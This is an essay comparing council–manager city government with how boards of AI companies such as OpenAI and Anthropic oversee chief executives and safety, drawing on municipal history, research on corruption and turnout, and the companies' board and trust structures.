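# Council–manager government as a model for board oversight of safety at AI companies

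## How council–manager cities and AI companies are governed

In council–manager government, voters elect a city council and the council appoints a professional manager to run the administration. The council sets policy, passes local laws and approves the budget. The manager carries out the policy, hires and supervises the staff, and keeps the job only as long as a majority of the council wants. The form began in small American cities shortly before the First World War and is now the most common form of city government in the United States. The *2018 Municipal Form of Government Survey* by the International City/County Management Association (ICMA), the managers' professional body, counted 4,386 municipalities that use it and 4,166 with a mayor and council. Among municipalities of more than 100,000 people, the share is nearly 62%, according to ICMA's *Council-Manager Form of Government* (2023),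 a brochure that promotes the form.

A company that builds advanced AI is governed in a similar way. Its board of directors appoints a chief executive to run the business day to day, and can dismiss them. People who want such companies to be careful often look to the power of dismissal, because the board can replace a chief executive who takes reckless risks with a dangerous system. Cities have used the same arrangement for more than a century, mostly in public view. Their experience is evidence about whether the power to dismiss a chief executive gives a board control over how the company handles safety, or only over who holds the top job.

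### Staunton, Sumter and Dayton

Staunton, Virginia, created the first city manager post in 1908 but kept its mayor–council government. The council passed an ordinance putting a "general manager" in charge of highways, parks, lights, water and purchasing. The mayor kept the police and fire departments, according to *Selected Articles on the City Manager Plan of Government* (Mabie, 1918), a handbook for debaters. *The City-Manager Plan of Municipal Government* (Massachusetts Constitutional Convention, 1917) identified a weakness in this arrangement: any later council could have voted to abolish the post, since it rested on an ordinance alone.

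Richard Childs, secretary of the National Short Ballot Organization, turned this local expedient into a general plan. His organization wanted voters to elect fewer officials and know more about each. Hundreds of cities were then adopting commission government, which began in Galveston, Texas. Under that system, about five elected commissioners made the laws together and each also ran a department. Childs kept the small elected body but put one appointed manager in charge of all the departments. His office drafted a charter, and the board of trade in Lockport, New York, backed it, but it failed in the state legislature in 1911. Sumter, South Carolina, adopted the plan the next year by a vote of three to one. The city advertised for a manager, preferably an engineer and not necessarily a local resident, and promised that there would be "no politics in the job".

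Dayton, Ohio, made the council–manager plan famous. *Business-Managing A City* (Marcosson, 1914), an admiring magazine article that the city's business association reprinted, reports that the city's debt per head had risen from $26.37 to $46.13 in ten years. In the autumn of 1912 the Chamber of Commerce appointed five businessmen, including John H. Patterson of the National Cash Register Company, to find a remedy, and they sketched a manager plan. In March 1913 a flood drove 90,000 people from their homes. The campaign's organisation survived the flood, voters approved the charter that August, and it took effect on 1 January 1914. The new commission offered the job of manager to George Goethals, the chief engineer of the Panama Canal. He declined, and the commission hired Henry Waite, an engineer from Cincinnati.

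Mabie called Sumter's system the first complete one of its kind. The Massachusetts Constitutional Convention said the first complete one was Dayton's, and counted about ninety cities with a manager by 1917.

### Who does what

Dayton's charter became the model for other cities. Under it, voters elected a council of five, called commissioners, from the city at large on a ballot without party labels. The commissioners passed ordinances, raised taxes, voted appropriations and appointed the manager, and they could investigate any department. One of them held the title of mayor but did little more than preside. The mayor earned $1,800 a year and the other commissioners $1,200 each, and the commission paid the manager $12,500.

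The manager advised the commission and could speak but not vote at its meetings. He enforced the laws and drew up the annual budget, which the commission could accept or change. He also appointed the heads of five departments (law, finance, public welfare, public safety and public service) and, within civil service rules, their staff, and he could dismiss them for cause. The department heads answered to him in all matters.

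Modern council–manager governments differ mainly in minor details. Voters now elect the mayor directly in 69% of council–manager communities, according to ICMA, but the mayor is typically still one voting member of the council. A majority of the council can dismiss the manager at any time, subject to local law and any employment agreement. Nearly all charters also include a non-interference rule, which forbids council members from dealing with department heads except through the manager.

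Authority therefore passes from voters to the council, then to the manager, then to department heads, and the manager holds none of it by right. The Town of Coventry's *Council-Manager Form of Government*, a Rhode Island town's guide for its residents, describes the split between council and manager as a practical division of work, not a structural division of authority. Through its control of the manager and the budget, a council can involve itself in administration as deeply as it likes. The doctrine that elected bodies should decide policy and professionals should carry it out, which scholars call the politics–administration dichotomy, is a norm, and the council can legally do both.

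### The elected mayor, and Childs's case against him

In a mayor–council city, voters elect the chief executive. The mayor and council hold power independently, like a president and a congress, so a council that thinks the mayor is incompetent must usually wait for the next election. Claremont McKenna College lists five major Californian cities with this system: Los Angeles, San Francisco, Oakland, Fresno and San Diego. San Diego switched from council–manager government, and the City of Georgetown's older guide, *Council / Manager Form of Government*, lists it under that system.

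Much of the case against elected mayors was about efficiency. Childs also argued, in a 1913 essay that Mabie reprinted, that an executive whom nobody controls is dangerous, so legislators refuse to give him the powers that good administration needs. Childs argued that they instead try to run technical matters by detailed legislation, and do it badly.

Childs's main example was fire prevention. After the Asch building fire of 1911 killed 146 garment workers in New York, two fire-prevention bills reached the mayor. According to Childs, the mayor rejected the better one because he suspected that an enemy, the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst, had prepared it, though Childs conceded that this account might be unfair to the mayor. The city did set up a fire prevention bureau, but Childs argued that nobody could safely give it the wide powers it needed because it was under the same independent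 mayor.

Now suppose the city had a "controlled executive" and people died in a building fire. The public would blame the council, which clearly had the power to prevent it. The council would hold its manager to account, asking whether he appointed experts or amateurs and whether he had enough inspectors. The manager, afraid for his job, would investigate the bureau until he found the fault and fixed it. Because the council can remove him at any time, it can safely give him and the bureau broad discretion.

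People now place a very similar hope in corporate boards. But in the story, the council learns that the inspections were poor only after a building has burned down in front of the whole city, and then relies on the threat of dismissal to get them improved. Childs did not explain how a council would find out earlier, which is a large omission for a hazard where the first disaster may be the one that matters.

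### A plan copied from the corporation

Reformers knowingly modelled council–manager government on the business corporation. In a magazine article, *The Little Boss and the Big Manager*, Howland (1916) compared the voters to stockholders, the commission to a board of directors, and the city manager to a corporation's general manager. The Massachusetts Constitutional Convention also compared the commission to a board of directors. Waite said that Dayton's charter followed the basic organisation of all large corporations, and that it had five commissioners and five departments because Patterson had brought the "rule of five" from his own company's charts. Marcosson watched the commissioners interview a candidate for manager and thought the scene could have taken place in a corporate board room.

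The plan's resemblance to a business also helped it win support. In *The Politics of Reform in Municipal Government in the Progressive Era*, Hays (1964) argues that municipal reform came mainly from leading businessmen and allied professionals rather than from the wider public they claimed to represent. He cites Leonard White, who studied city managers in the 1920s and found that businessmen seeking a cure for bad government were drawn to the plan because it looked like their own firms. One researcher found that chambers of commerce or business-dominated committees started the campaign in 29 of the Oklahoma cities examined.

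Opponents saw a danger in the same feature. A Dayton ward politician, the "Little Boss" of Howland's title, objected to letting one group of men both vote the money and control its spending. He then saw how the arrangement could help him in the next election: "Ya only have to elect three men, an' ya've got th' whole works." He was right that controlling three members is enough when five people hold all the authority, and a board can likewise be captured by controlling a majority of its members.

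Reformers modeled council–manager government on companies, so it is unsurprising that boards resemble councils. Companies can learn from cities only where cities changed the design after borrowing it, or used it long enough to see how it fails.

In a debate published in 1916, Childs told managers who wanted secure tenure that they had misunderstood the job. He said that a city manager, unlike a private corporation's manager, is the agent of a community, and that democracy comes before efficiency and economy. Dayton's manager had no vote on the commission, whereas a company's chief executive usually sits on the board as a full director. Citizens have one vote each, while shareholders normally vote in proportion to their shares. A founder with enough votes to replace the directors is therefore more like an elected mayor than a city manager, even if the founder formally reports to the board.

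### The company side

A company's **board** is the group of directors who hold legal authority over it. Shareholders usually elect them, though some AI companies let another body choose some or all of them. Most directors have other jobs, as Dayton's commissioners did, and learn about the company mainly from meetings and reports.

The **chief executive** runs the company day to day under the board's authority. He or she hires the senior staff, who hire everyone else, and decides most questions that don't reach a board meeting.

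**Safety staff** test AI models (trained AI systems, such as the one behind a chatbot) for dangerous abilities. For example, they might check whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. They also design safeguards and advise on releases, but somebody above them normally decides whether to release a model.

A **safety framework** is a company's published policy on which model abilities are dangerous and what the company must do when a model has them. For example, it might require certain protections to be in place before the company releases a model that can break into well-defended computer networks. It is similar to a city's building code, except that it is primarily a rule the company sets for itself rather than a law.

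A **public benefit corporation** is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. The form gives directors more room to accept a commercial loss for the sake of safety. However, the public has no vote in choosing the directors who must weigh its interests, whereas a city's voters elect its council.

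### Two ways to match the parts

The city's manager can stand for either of two people in an AI company.

| In the city | Manager as chief executive | Manager as head of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Shareholders, or whoever else elects the directors | Shareholders, or whoever else elects the directors |
| Council | Board | Board |
| Manager | Chief executive | Head of safety |
| Department heads and staff | Heads of research, product, safety and so on, with their staff | Safety staff |
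| Left without a counterpart | Nobody | Chief executive |

Treating the manager as the chief executive fits the legal structure. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, who controls the departments. Safety is one of those departments. Its staff are in roughly the same position as Dayton's fire chief and health officer, whom the manager appointed rather than the commission. The fire prevention bureau in Childs's essay, his closest equivalent to a safety team, is also under the manager. A board unhappy with the safety work would ordinarily act through the chief executive.

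The other reading compares the city manager to a company's head of safety, who has narrower authority. It is closer to what many people want, which is a qualified professional, chosen on merit, who carries out the board's safety policy without commercial pressure, as the manager was supposed to run the city without ward politics. Sumter's advertisement called the manager's work "purely that of an expert", a description that would suit such a post. But the manager's authority came from running every department and preparing the whole budget, and a head of safety runs one department on a budget that somebody else proposes. Dayton's manager answered directly to the commission, whereas a head of safety is usually separated from the board by a chief executive who can overrule or dismiss them.

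The manager's job would not give a head of safety the independence that people have in mind. Childs wanted the manager to be strictly the council's servant, with no fixed term and no protection against swift removal. The auditor or attorney whom some councils appoint directly is a better model for a head of safety whom the chief executive cannot dismiss. Springfield, Ohio, removed its auditor from the manager's control in this way in its 1913 charter. The usual argument for doing so was that somebody should check the manager's spending.

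Unless otherwise stated, the comparison below treats a company's board as the council, its chief executive as the manager, and its safety staff as a city department.

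## How well the model has worked in cities

Childs promised that a council with the power to dismiss its manager would get better administration. Researchers have tested this mostly by comparing council–manager cities with mayor–council cities. They have found signs of less corruption and somewhat sounder finances in council–manager cities, and fairly consistent signs of lower voter turnout. They know much less about whether council–manager cities are better run.

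### Carr's review

Jered Carr, of the University of Illinois Chicago, reviewed the research in *What Have We Learned about the Performance of Council-Manager Government?* (2015). He assessed ten propositions, all versions of the claim that council–manager governments perform better than mayor–council governments. Pruitt, Artis and Block (2023), in *Social Science Research on Different Forms of Local Governance*, a memo for the commission reviewing the charter of Richmond, Virginia, put the number of studies he covered at 76. Six of the claims fared as follows, according to that memo and to Drapalova and Lapuente (2017), in *Do City Managers Improve Government Performance?*

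| Claim about council–manager cities | State of the evidence in 2015 |
|---|---|
| They adopt broad, strategic policies more often | Considerable support, but many studies found no difference |
| They take up new practices more often | At least four studies agreed; a larger number found no significant difference |
| Fewer of their residents vote | Consistent support, and the largest difference between the two forms |
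| They consult residents more in other ways, such as hearings and surveys | Three studies: two found no difference and one found a small one |
| Their top administrators spend more of their time on management | Supported |
| They are better managed | Hardly tested |

The claim that council–manager governments are better managed matters most to anyone who wants to copy the model. Carr concludes in his abstract, reprinted in SIAM's *Member News* (2016), a blog for scholars of public administration, that this claim "has yet to be seriously engaged in this literature". He thought the field lacked both a theory of why these governments would be better managed and the evidence to test one.

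Later summaries disagree about whether cities with this form of government do better. Lu (2024), in *Summary Report for the Lansing Charter Commission*, told a Michigan city that council–manager governments generally do better on efficiency, management and finances. Ford (2021), in *Is the Council-Manager Form of Government the Right Form of Government?*, interpreted Carr as finding that the link between form and effectiveness is unclear. Ford is closer to Carr's own words, and he had no obvious reason to play down the form's success, because he sat on the council of a city with a manager and thought the case for professional management was strong.

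### Corruption

One of the best results for the form comes from *Ethics by Design* (2019), in which Kimberly Nelson and Whitney Afonso found that council–manager cities were 57% less likely than mayor–council cities to have a corruption conviction, after adjusting for other differences between the cities. The estimate rests on only 146 cases in 66 cities over two decades, according to *Study Shows Less Corruption in City Manager Systems*, an article from the National Civic League, which has campaigned for professional city government since the Progressive Era. A conviction also requires somebody to notice the crime and prosecute it, so a very corrupt city can go years without one.

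In *Hot town, corruption in the city*, Afonso and Nelson tested two theories about corruption with data from 1990 to 2020. Mayor–council cities should have less corruption if voters watch an elected mayor closely and punish misconduct, while council–manager cities should have less if a manager's professional training and career incentives matter more. Population and poverty may influence both a city's choice of government and its level of corruption, so Afonso and Nelson used propensity scores, which estimate how likely a city was to have a manager given its measured characteristics, and compared cities with similar scores. The cities with managers still had a lower risk of corruption.

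This supports council–manager government in cities, but the benefit may be hard to reproduce in a company. If Afonso and Nelson are right about the cause, much of the benefit comes from the manager's profession, and the council's power to dismiss the manager may contribute little. City managers build careers by moving between cities, and their professional body has a code of ethics, which the National Civic League lists among the possible reasons for the difference. Chief executives of AI companies have no comparable profession to answer to, and some founded their companies and may never need another employer.

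### Money

A credit rating is an agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to repay, and cities with lower ratings pay more to borrow. Lee, Park and Butler (2023), in *Forms of government and municipal financial performance*, at first found that mayor–council cities had lower ratings. They then sorted cities more finely, by how much influence the mayor had over appointing the chief administrative officer, the city's most senior unelected official. Ratings were lower where the mayor had more influence, regardless of the city's official form of government. An earlier conference paper, Lee and Park's *The Effects of Municipal Structure on Bond Credit Ratings* (2019), used a 2011 ICMA survey of 3,566 municipalities. It used ordered probit, a kind of regression for ranked outcomes, and controlled for each city's economy, population and finances.

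If the more detailed result is right, the formal structure matters less than whether one powerful politician can choose the administrator. A company whose founder decides in practice who runs it could resemble the lower-rated cities, even if its board has full legal authority.

The financial benefit of having a manager seems to be small. Pruitt and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Benedict Jimenez that compared the most political cities with the most managerial ones and found a difference in budget solvency of only $4–5 million. They also argue that the link between form of government and finances is probably causal because it survives many statistical controls. That claim is too strong, because controls account only for measured differences. Sahn's *Reform Reconsidered* (2023) followed cities from 1900 to 1934, when many changed their form of government. It found limited evidence that changes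 to the council affected total spending or revenue, though cities that insulated their administrators from elections did spend more on capital projects.

Drapalova and Lapuente looked for the same benefits in 209 municipalities in Catalonia, Spain. All had a powerful mayor. In some, a tenured civil servant ran the administration, and in others the mayor had hired a manager and could dismiss that manager at will. The municipalities with managers answered requests for information 17 days sooner and scored 2.5 points higher on a 100-point transparency scale. Their finances were no better, and they were worse at collecting taxes.

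Drapalova and Lapuente's study is one of the few to compare administrators whom a politician can easily dismiss, in this case city managers, with administrators who have secure jobs. The managers were more open with the public, but they also differed in training and outlook, so job insecurity may not be the reason. It is also possible that more open towns were more likely to hire managers. Drapalova and Lapuente tried to account for this by using each town's distance from Barcelona, which pioneered city managers in the region, to predict which towns would hire one, but they could not rule it out.

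### Turnout

A council is supposed to control the manager on the voters' behalf, so turnout in council elections matters. Studies since the 1960s have mostly found lower turnout in cities with managers, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

For *Municipal Institutions and Voter Turnout in Local Elections* (2003), Hajnal and Lewis surveyed California city clerks and obtained usable turnout figures for 350 cities. Turnout among registered voters was about 8 percentage points higher in mayor–council cities than in council–manager cities, and about 16 points higher in elections that did not coincide with a major state or national contest. Both results were only marginally significant, and 97% of the cities had managers, which leaves roughly ten without one for comparison. Election timing made a far larger difference, with turnout 36 points higher when a city voted on the day of a presidential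 election than when it voted on a date of its own.

Holbrook and Weinschenk (2013), in *Campaigns, Mobilization, and Turnout in Mayoral Elections*, studied 340 elections in 144 large cities. Once they accounted for campaign spending, the turnout gap between the two forms shrank to less than one point and was indistinguishable from zero. This may not refute the older studies, because higher spending could be how an elected mayor raises turnout. Candidates spent more in mayor–council cities, perhaps because the office is worth more there, and the gap became significant again when Holbrook and Weinschenk left spending out of the analysis.

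Historical data avoid part of this problem, because researchers can watch the same city before and after a reform. In *When Progressives Took Power*, Carreri, Payson and Thompson (2023) followed 455 cities from 1900 to 1940. They compared changes in cities that reformed their government with changes over the same years in cities that did not (a difference-in-differences design). Turnout fell in the reformed cities, while spending patterns did not change significantly.

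Reformers wanted to keep ward politics out of administration. They seem to have succeeded partly by making local elections less interesting, and interest groups can more easily capture a council that few people watch.

### Which cities choose a manager

All these comparisons have a selection problem, because cities choose their own form of government. Lu reports that higher-income communities tend to choose managers. Suppose that every rich suburb hired a manager and every poor industrial city elected a mayor. The suburbs would have better credit and probably fewer scandals even if the form of government made no difference. Researchers can adjust for income and poverty, but it is harder to adjust for the civic habits that might lead a town both to hire a manager and to govern itself well.

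Race, as well as income, may have influenced which cities adopted managers. In a working paper circulated by a member of the Cambridge Charter Review Committee (2023), in Massachusetts, three political scientists argue that northern cities adopted managers to protect local government from Black voters. They found that cities which received more Black migrants from the South between 1940 and 1970 were more likely to switch from a mayor to a manager, which put an appointed official in charge of budgeting and hiring. Anyone who proposes to insulate a company's safety decisions from pressure should therefore say whose pressure they mean, because taking an office out of politics can mean taking it away from particular people.

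The labels "mayor–council" and "council–manager" are also a poor guide to how cities are run. *Municipal Reform in Mayor-Council Cities* (Frederickson, Logan and Wood, 2003) reports that 24% of mayor–council cities had a chief administrative officer in 1972 and more than half did by the end of the century. This officer proposed the budget in 82% of the mayor–council cities that had one, and the city manager did so in 95% of council–manager cities. State laws also required many cities of both kinds to follow competitive bidding and civil service rules and to have independent audits. Much of the research therefore compares one group of professionally run cities with another. This makes the many null results weaker evidence against professional management, but it doesn't show that a council's power to dismiss its manager works.

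Averages also reveal little about how the arrangement breaks down. Two notorious cases are more useful for that.

### Kansas City: the council was captured

Kansas City, Missouri, adopted a council–manager charter in 1925. The charter replaced a two-chamber council of 32 members with a single council of nine, including the mayor. Tom Pendergast, who ran the city's strongest Democratic machine, did not fight the change because he reasoned that nine men should be as easy to get along with as 32.

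The Democrats won the first election under the charter by five seats to four. The new majority lawfully appointed as manager Henry McElroy, a businessman and former county judge who was loyal to the machine. McElroy gave city jobs to the machine's supporters, and the city bought concrete from Pendergast's company. In 1932 the city took over its police force from the state, which put McElroy in charge of the officers who might have investigated him. The machine kept its majority partly through election fraud. After the 1936 election, federal prosecutors convicted more than 250 people of crimes connected with the vote.

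The council could have dismissed McElroy at any time during his thirteen years in office, but it kept him because he was doing what its majority wanted. He resigned in April 1939, the month a federal grand jury indicted Pendergast for tax evasion. Auditors later found that McElroy's bookkeeping had hidden a deficit of nearly $20 million. Reformers won the council in 1940 and appointed L. P. Cookingham, who worked under the same charter as McElroy and became one of the most respected managers in the country.

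Kansas City had no honest elections or other outside check that could remove a bad council. Carr (2023), in *Introduction to Municipal Governance Structure*, describes the separation of powers in a mayor–council city as an obstacle to tyranny. Kansas City had given up that separation, so Pendergast needed only five council votes to control the city. Federal officials who were independent of his political machine eventually broke it.

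### Bell: the manager enriched himself

Bell is a small, mostly working-class city in Los Angeles County. Its council hired Robert Rizzo as chief administrator in 1993 at a salary of $72,000. By 2010 his salary was almost $800,000, and his total compensation, including benefits, was about $1.5 million.

A 2005 election in which residents approved a city charter made this easier. Fewer than 400 people voted, and probably few of them realised that the charter would free the council from a state limit on its members' pay. Council members were soon collecting nearly $100,000 a year for part-time work, with much of the pay coming from seats on city boards that hardly ever met. They could still dismiss Rizzo, but they were now making a lot of money under his administration.

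When a resident asked for the pay figures in 2008, the city gave him a document that drastically understated them. Prosecutors later alleged that Rizzo had written his own employment contracts and never obtained the council's approval. The city's outside auditors had passed its accounts. In July 2010, two *Los Angeles Times* reporters, Jeff Gottlieb and Ruben Vives, published the salaries. Rizzo resigned within days and was later sentenced to twelve years in prison. Voters removed the council the following March.

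Bell had nobody who could check the manager's figures independently and publish the results. An auditor whom the council appointed directly and Rizzo could not dismiss would have helped, but only if the auditor also reported to the public, because the council was profiting too. Bell's residents acted quickly once they knew, whereas in Kansas City many people knew who ran the city and still could not vote the machine out.

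### Four predictions for AI companies

The evidence from cities is about cost, corruption and services. Councils often see problems in these areas and can usually correct them after the first mistake. None of the research covers rare catastrophes, and fifty years of honest accounts would not show whether a council would have prevented an unprecedented disaster. The city record is therefore a better guide to whom a chief executive will obey than to whether obedience will keep an AI system safe. Within that limit, it suggests four predictions.

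1. The power of dismissal makes a chief executive responsive to whoever controls the board. McElroy served his council's majority faithfully, and the majority belonged to Pendergast. A chief executive should likewise take safety more seriously when a majority of directors clearly cares about it, and should have little reason to when the majority cares mainly about growth.

2. Chief executives come to shape the policies that they are supposed to carry out. City managers in a 1997 survey cited by Frederickson and colleagues rated policy innovation at 74 out of 100 for importance in their work, and the classical manager's role at 63. In an AI company, management should end up writing most of the safety framework that the board approves.

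3. Control fails when the board learns only what the chief executive tells it. Directors who rely on management's reports should learn of serious safety problems late, and often from employees or journalists, as the people of Bell learned about Rizzo's pay.

4. Control fails when nobody outside the company holds the board to account. A board can keep every legal power it needs and never use it, as Kansas City's council did for thirteen years. If no outsider can remove or expose directors who neglect safety, their power to dismiss the chief executive should do little to protect the public.

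## Who appoints the board, and who can remove it

Voters in a council–manager city elect the council for a fixed term, and in many cities they can also remove a member before the term ends. If enough of them sign a petition, the city must hold a special vote, called a recall, on whether the member keeps the seat. The residents of Bell used a recall in March 2011, eight months after they learned what their council members earned. State open-meetings laws also generally require a council to deliberate and vote in public, although it can usually discuss a manager's performance in a closed session.

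The manager has no say in who sits on the council. The council's power to dismiss the manager depends on this, because a council could hardly control a manager who chose its members. Even in Kansas City, McElroy depended on Pendergast's majority and could not have replaced it himself.

Nearly every company's board can dismiss its chief executive, so it also matters who can dismiss the board and how much influence the chief executive has over those people.

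### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a business that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it proposed to end that control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is registered, and California, where it has its headquarters, could challenge the plan because they supervise charities. Delaware's review took just over a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025 both accepted a different plan, under which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would control a new public benefit corporation and own 26% of it.

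Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. This power comes with a special class of shares that only the Foundation's board can decide to give up. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

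Shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, and shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. Both limits are reported in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former employee. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the removal would need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes. This protection for directors will weaken if OpenAI issues more shares and the Foundation's percentage falls.

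These rules would give the Foundation strong control if its directors were independent of the company, but nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. When the agreements took effect, the only Foundation director outside the company's board was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The attorneys general required a second within a year. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics published a year after the agreements. Two months before appointing him, the Foundation had put two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, on both boards.

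Suppose Kolter and Christiano concluded that the company's directors were neglecting safety and wanted the Foundation to replace them. If the decision takes a simple majority of all eleven Foundation directors, they would need four more votes, all from people who sit on the board they want to replace. A city would have the same problem if its only voters were nine council members and two other residents.

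The attorneys general saw the conflict and required directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties. Outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer provide the training. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors could keep the two roles apart. It argued that if most of them put the company first, the Foundation's power would mainly protect the sitting directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

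The Foundation will also receive additional shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Although the money would go to charity, this gives the board a financial reason to prefer speed to caution.

The agreements also require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who meets that test. *OpenAI Report Card* lists several relationships that a stricter judge might question. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, also runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements. These ties give directors personal reasons to stay on good terms with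 the chief executive, though they don't prove that anybody neglected safety.

Legally, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is closer to a city manager than the heads of most rival companies are. The board can dismiss him, and he has only one vote on it. Buying more shares would not let him appoint friendlier directors, because only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint them. An earlier board did dismiss him in November 2023, but he was back within days.

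### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before the sale, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that the trust elects four directors and that the shareholders, whom the founders can outvote, elect three.

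Public investors get almost no control. Their shares can carry at most 49.9% of the general vote, however many Anthropic issues, and according to the filing they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that Anthropic's large business partners, including Amazon and Google, mainly hold shares with no vote. The founders can use their majority only if most of them agree how to vote. Otherwise, their share follows the split among public shareholders. Their majority lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, but the trust's power has no end date.

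Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president of the company and chair of its board. The equivalent in a city would be a manager who votes on the council and a deputy manager who presides over it. Even so, the four directors the trust elects could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive without the other three, and the founders could not remove those four in response. But the founders could vote to keep him on the board, so his successor might have to answer to him as a director.

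All this assumes that the trust fills its seats. It had not done so in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who had read the company's certificate of incorporation. A director had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. He would not have that vote on any question where he had a conflict of interest, presumably including his own dismissal. But the trust could have lost an ordinary dispute about safety because it had not filled the seat, even though it had the right to choose a majority of the board.

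The trustees are supposed to be independent of Anthropic's investors and managers. When Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, had become a trustee, it said the trustees hold no shares in the company and take no part of its profits. The others in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also pointed out that the founders helped choose the first trustees. The trustees now choose their own successors.

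Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That matters most when trustees choose directors, which is their main power, because it is hard to tell which candidates would stand up to a chief executive on a technical question without knowing something about the subject. It matters less otherwise, because trustees don't have to evaluate models themselves and the filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management.

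It is also uncertain how secure the trust is. An early critique, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. loops found no way to override the trust without its consent in the certificate in force before the sale of shares, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

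If Mowshowitz is right, the trust can check the chief executive only while he lacks the support of his co-founders or his staff. Employees might refuse to side with a reckless chief executive, but many of them own shares, and they would be voting on whether to overrule a body that had just put the company's growth at risk.

### Meta, SpaceX and Google DeepMind

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds a majority of its shareholder votes because his shares carry ten votes each, while those most investors own carry one. Shareholders elect all the directors every year. The board could lawfully dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace the board. Elon Musk also has voting control of SpaceX, which took over his AI company, xAI, in 2026. Directors of either company can advise the chief executive or resign in protest, but they can't keep him out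 of the job against his will.

The earlier comparison between such founders and elected mayors makes the founders seem more accountable than they are. A council that can't remove a mayor can at least wait for the next election, but Zuckerberg and Musk cast most of the votes in the elections they face.

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its head, Demis Hassabis, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, so Hassabis is more like a city's department head than its manager. Alphabet's board oversees Pichai and is also responsible for the company's search, advertising and driverless-car businesses. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of Alphabet's votes, so directors who wanted to slow DeepMind down for safety reasons would need the founders to at least tolerate the decision.

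Special voting shares are now common among technology companies, which usually adopt them to protect founders from investors. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Anthropic is unusual because it gave the power to fill most of its board seats to somebody other than its founders or investors.

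### Who stands where the voters stand

In a city, the power to appoint ultimately rests with residents, who have a right to vote and suffer if the city is badly run, while at the AI companies it rests with a much smaller group.

| | Who chooses most of the council or board | Who chooses those people |
|---|---|---|
| Council–manager city | Voters | Nobody; residents vote by right |
| OpenAI | The Foundation's directors | The Foundation's directors |
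| Anthropic | The trustees | The trustees |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody; he owns the votes |
| SpaceX | Musk | Nobody; he controls the votes |
| Alphabet | Shareholders, chiefly Page and Brin | Nobody; they own the votes |

As at Meta, the people at the top of the chain of appointment at OpenAI and Anthropic answer to no electorate, though the two companies look very different from Meta. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes both companies' solution as one in which "no one controls the board but the board itself". Many English town councils filled their own vacancies until 1835, when Parliament made them hold elections.

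The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the best candidates for a substitute electorate at OpenAI. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Voters in both states elect their attorney general, which gives the public a weak democratic link to the Foundation. The California agreement entitles that state's attorney general to meet members of the Foundation's board twice a year and senior company managers every quarter. The office can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major changes. Not For Private Gain argues that, in principle, attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission.

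But an attorney general can't vote a director out, and would have to show a court that the directors had broken a duty or an agreement. Poor judgment about a dangerous model may not breach either. In this role, an attorney general is more like the federal prosecutors who broke Kansas City's political machine, who won their convictions after the election fraud had taken place. The attorneys general had the most influence when OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring, and they would regain some if the company wanted to change the terms. One critic told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes should its structure get in the way of selling shares to the public. OpenAI and California's attorney general can end their agreement by mutual consent, without a public vote.

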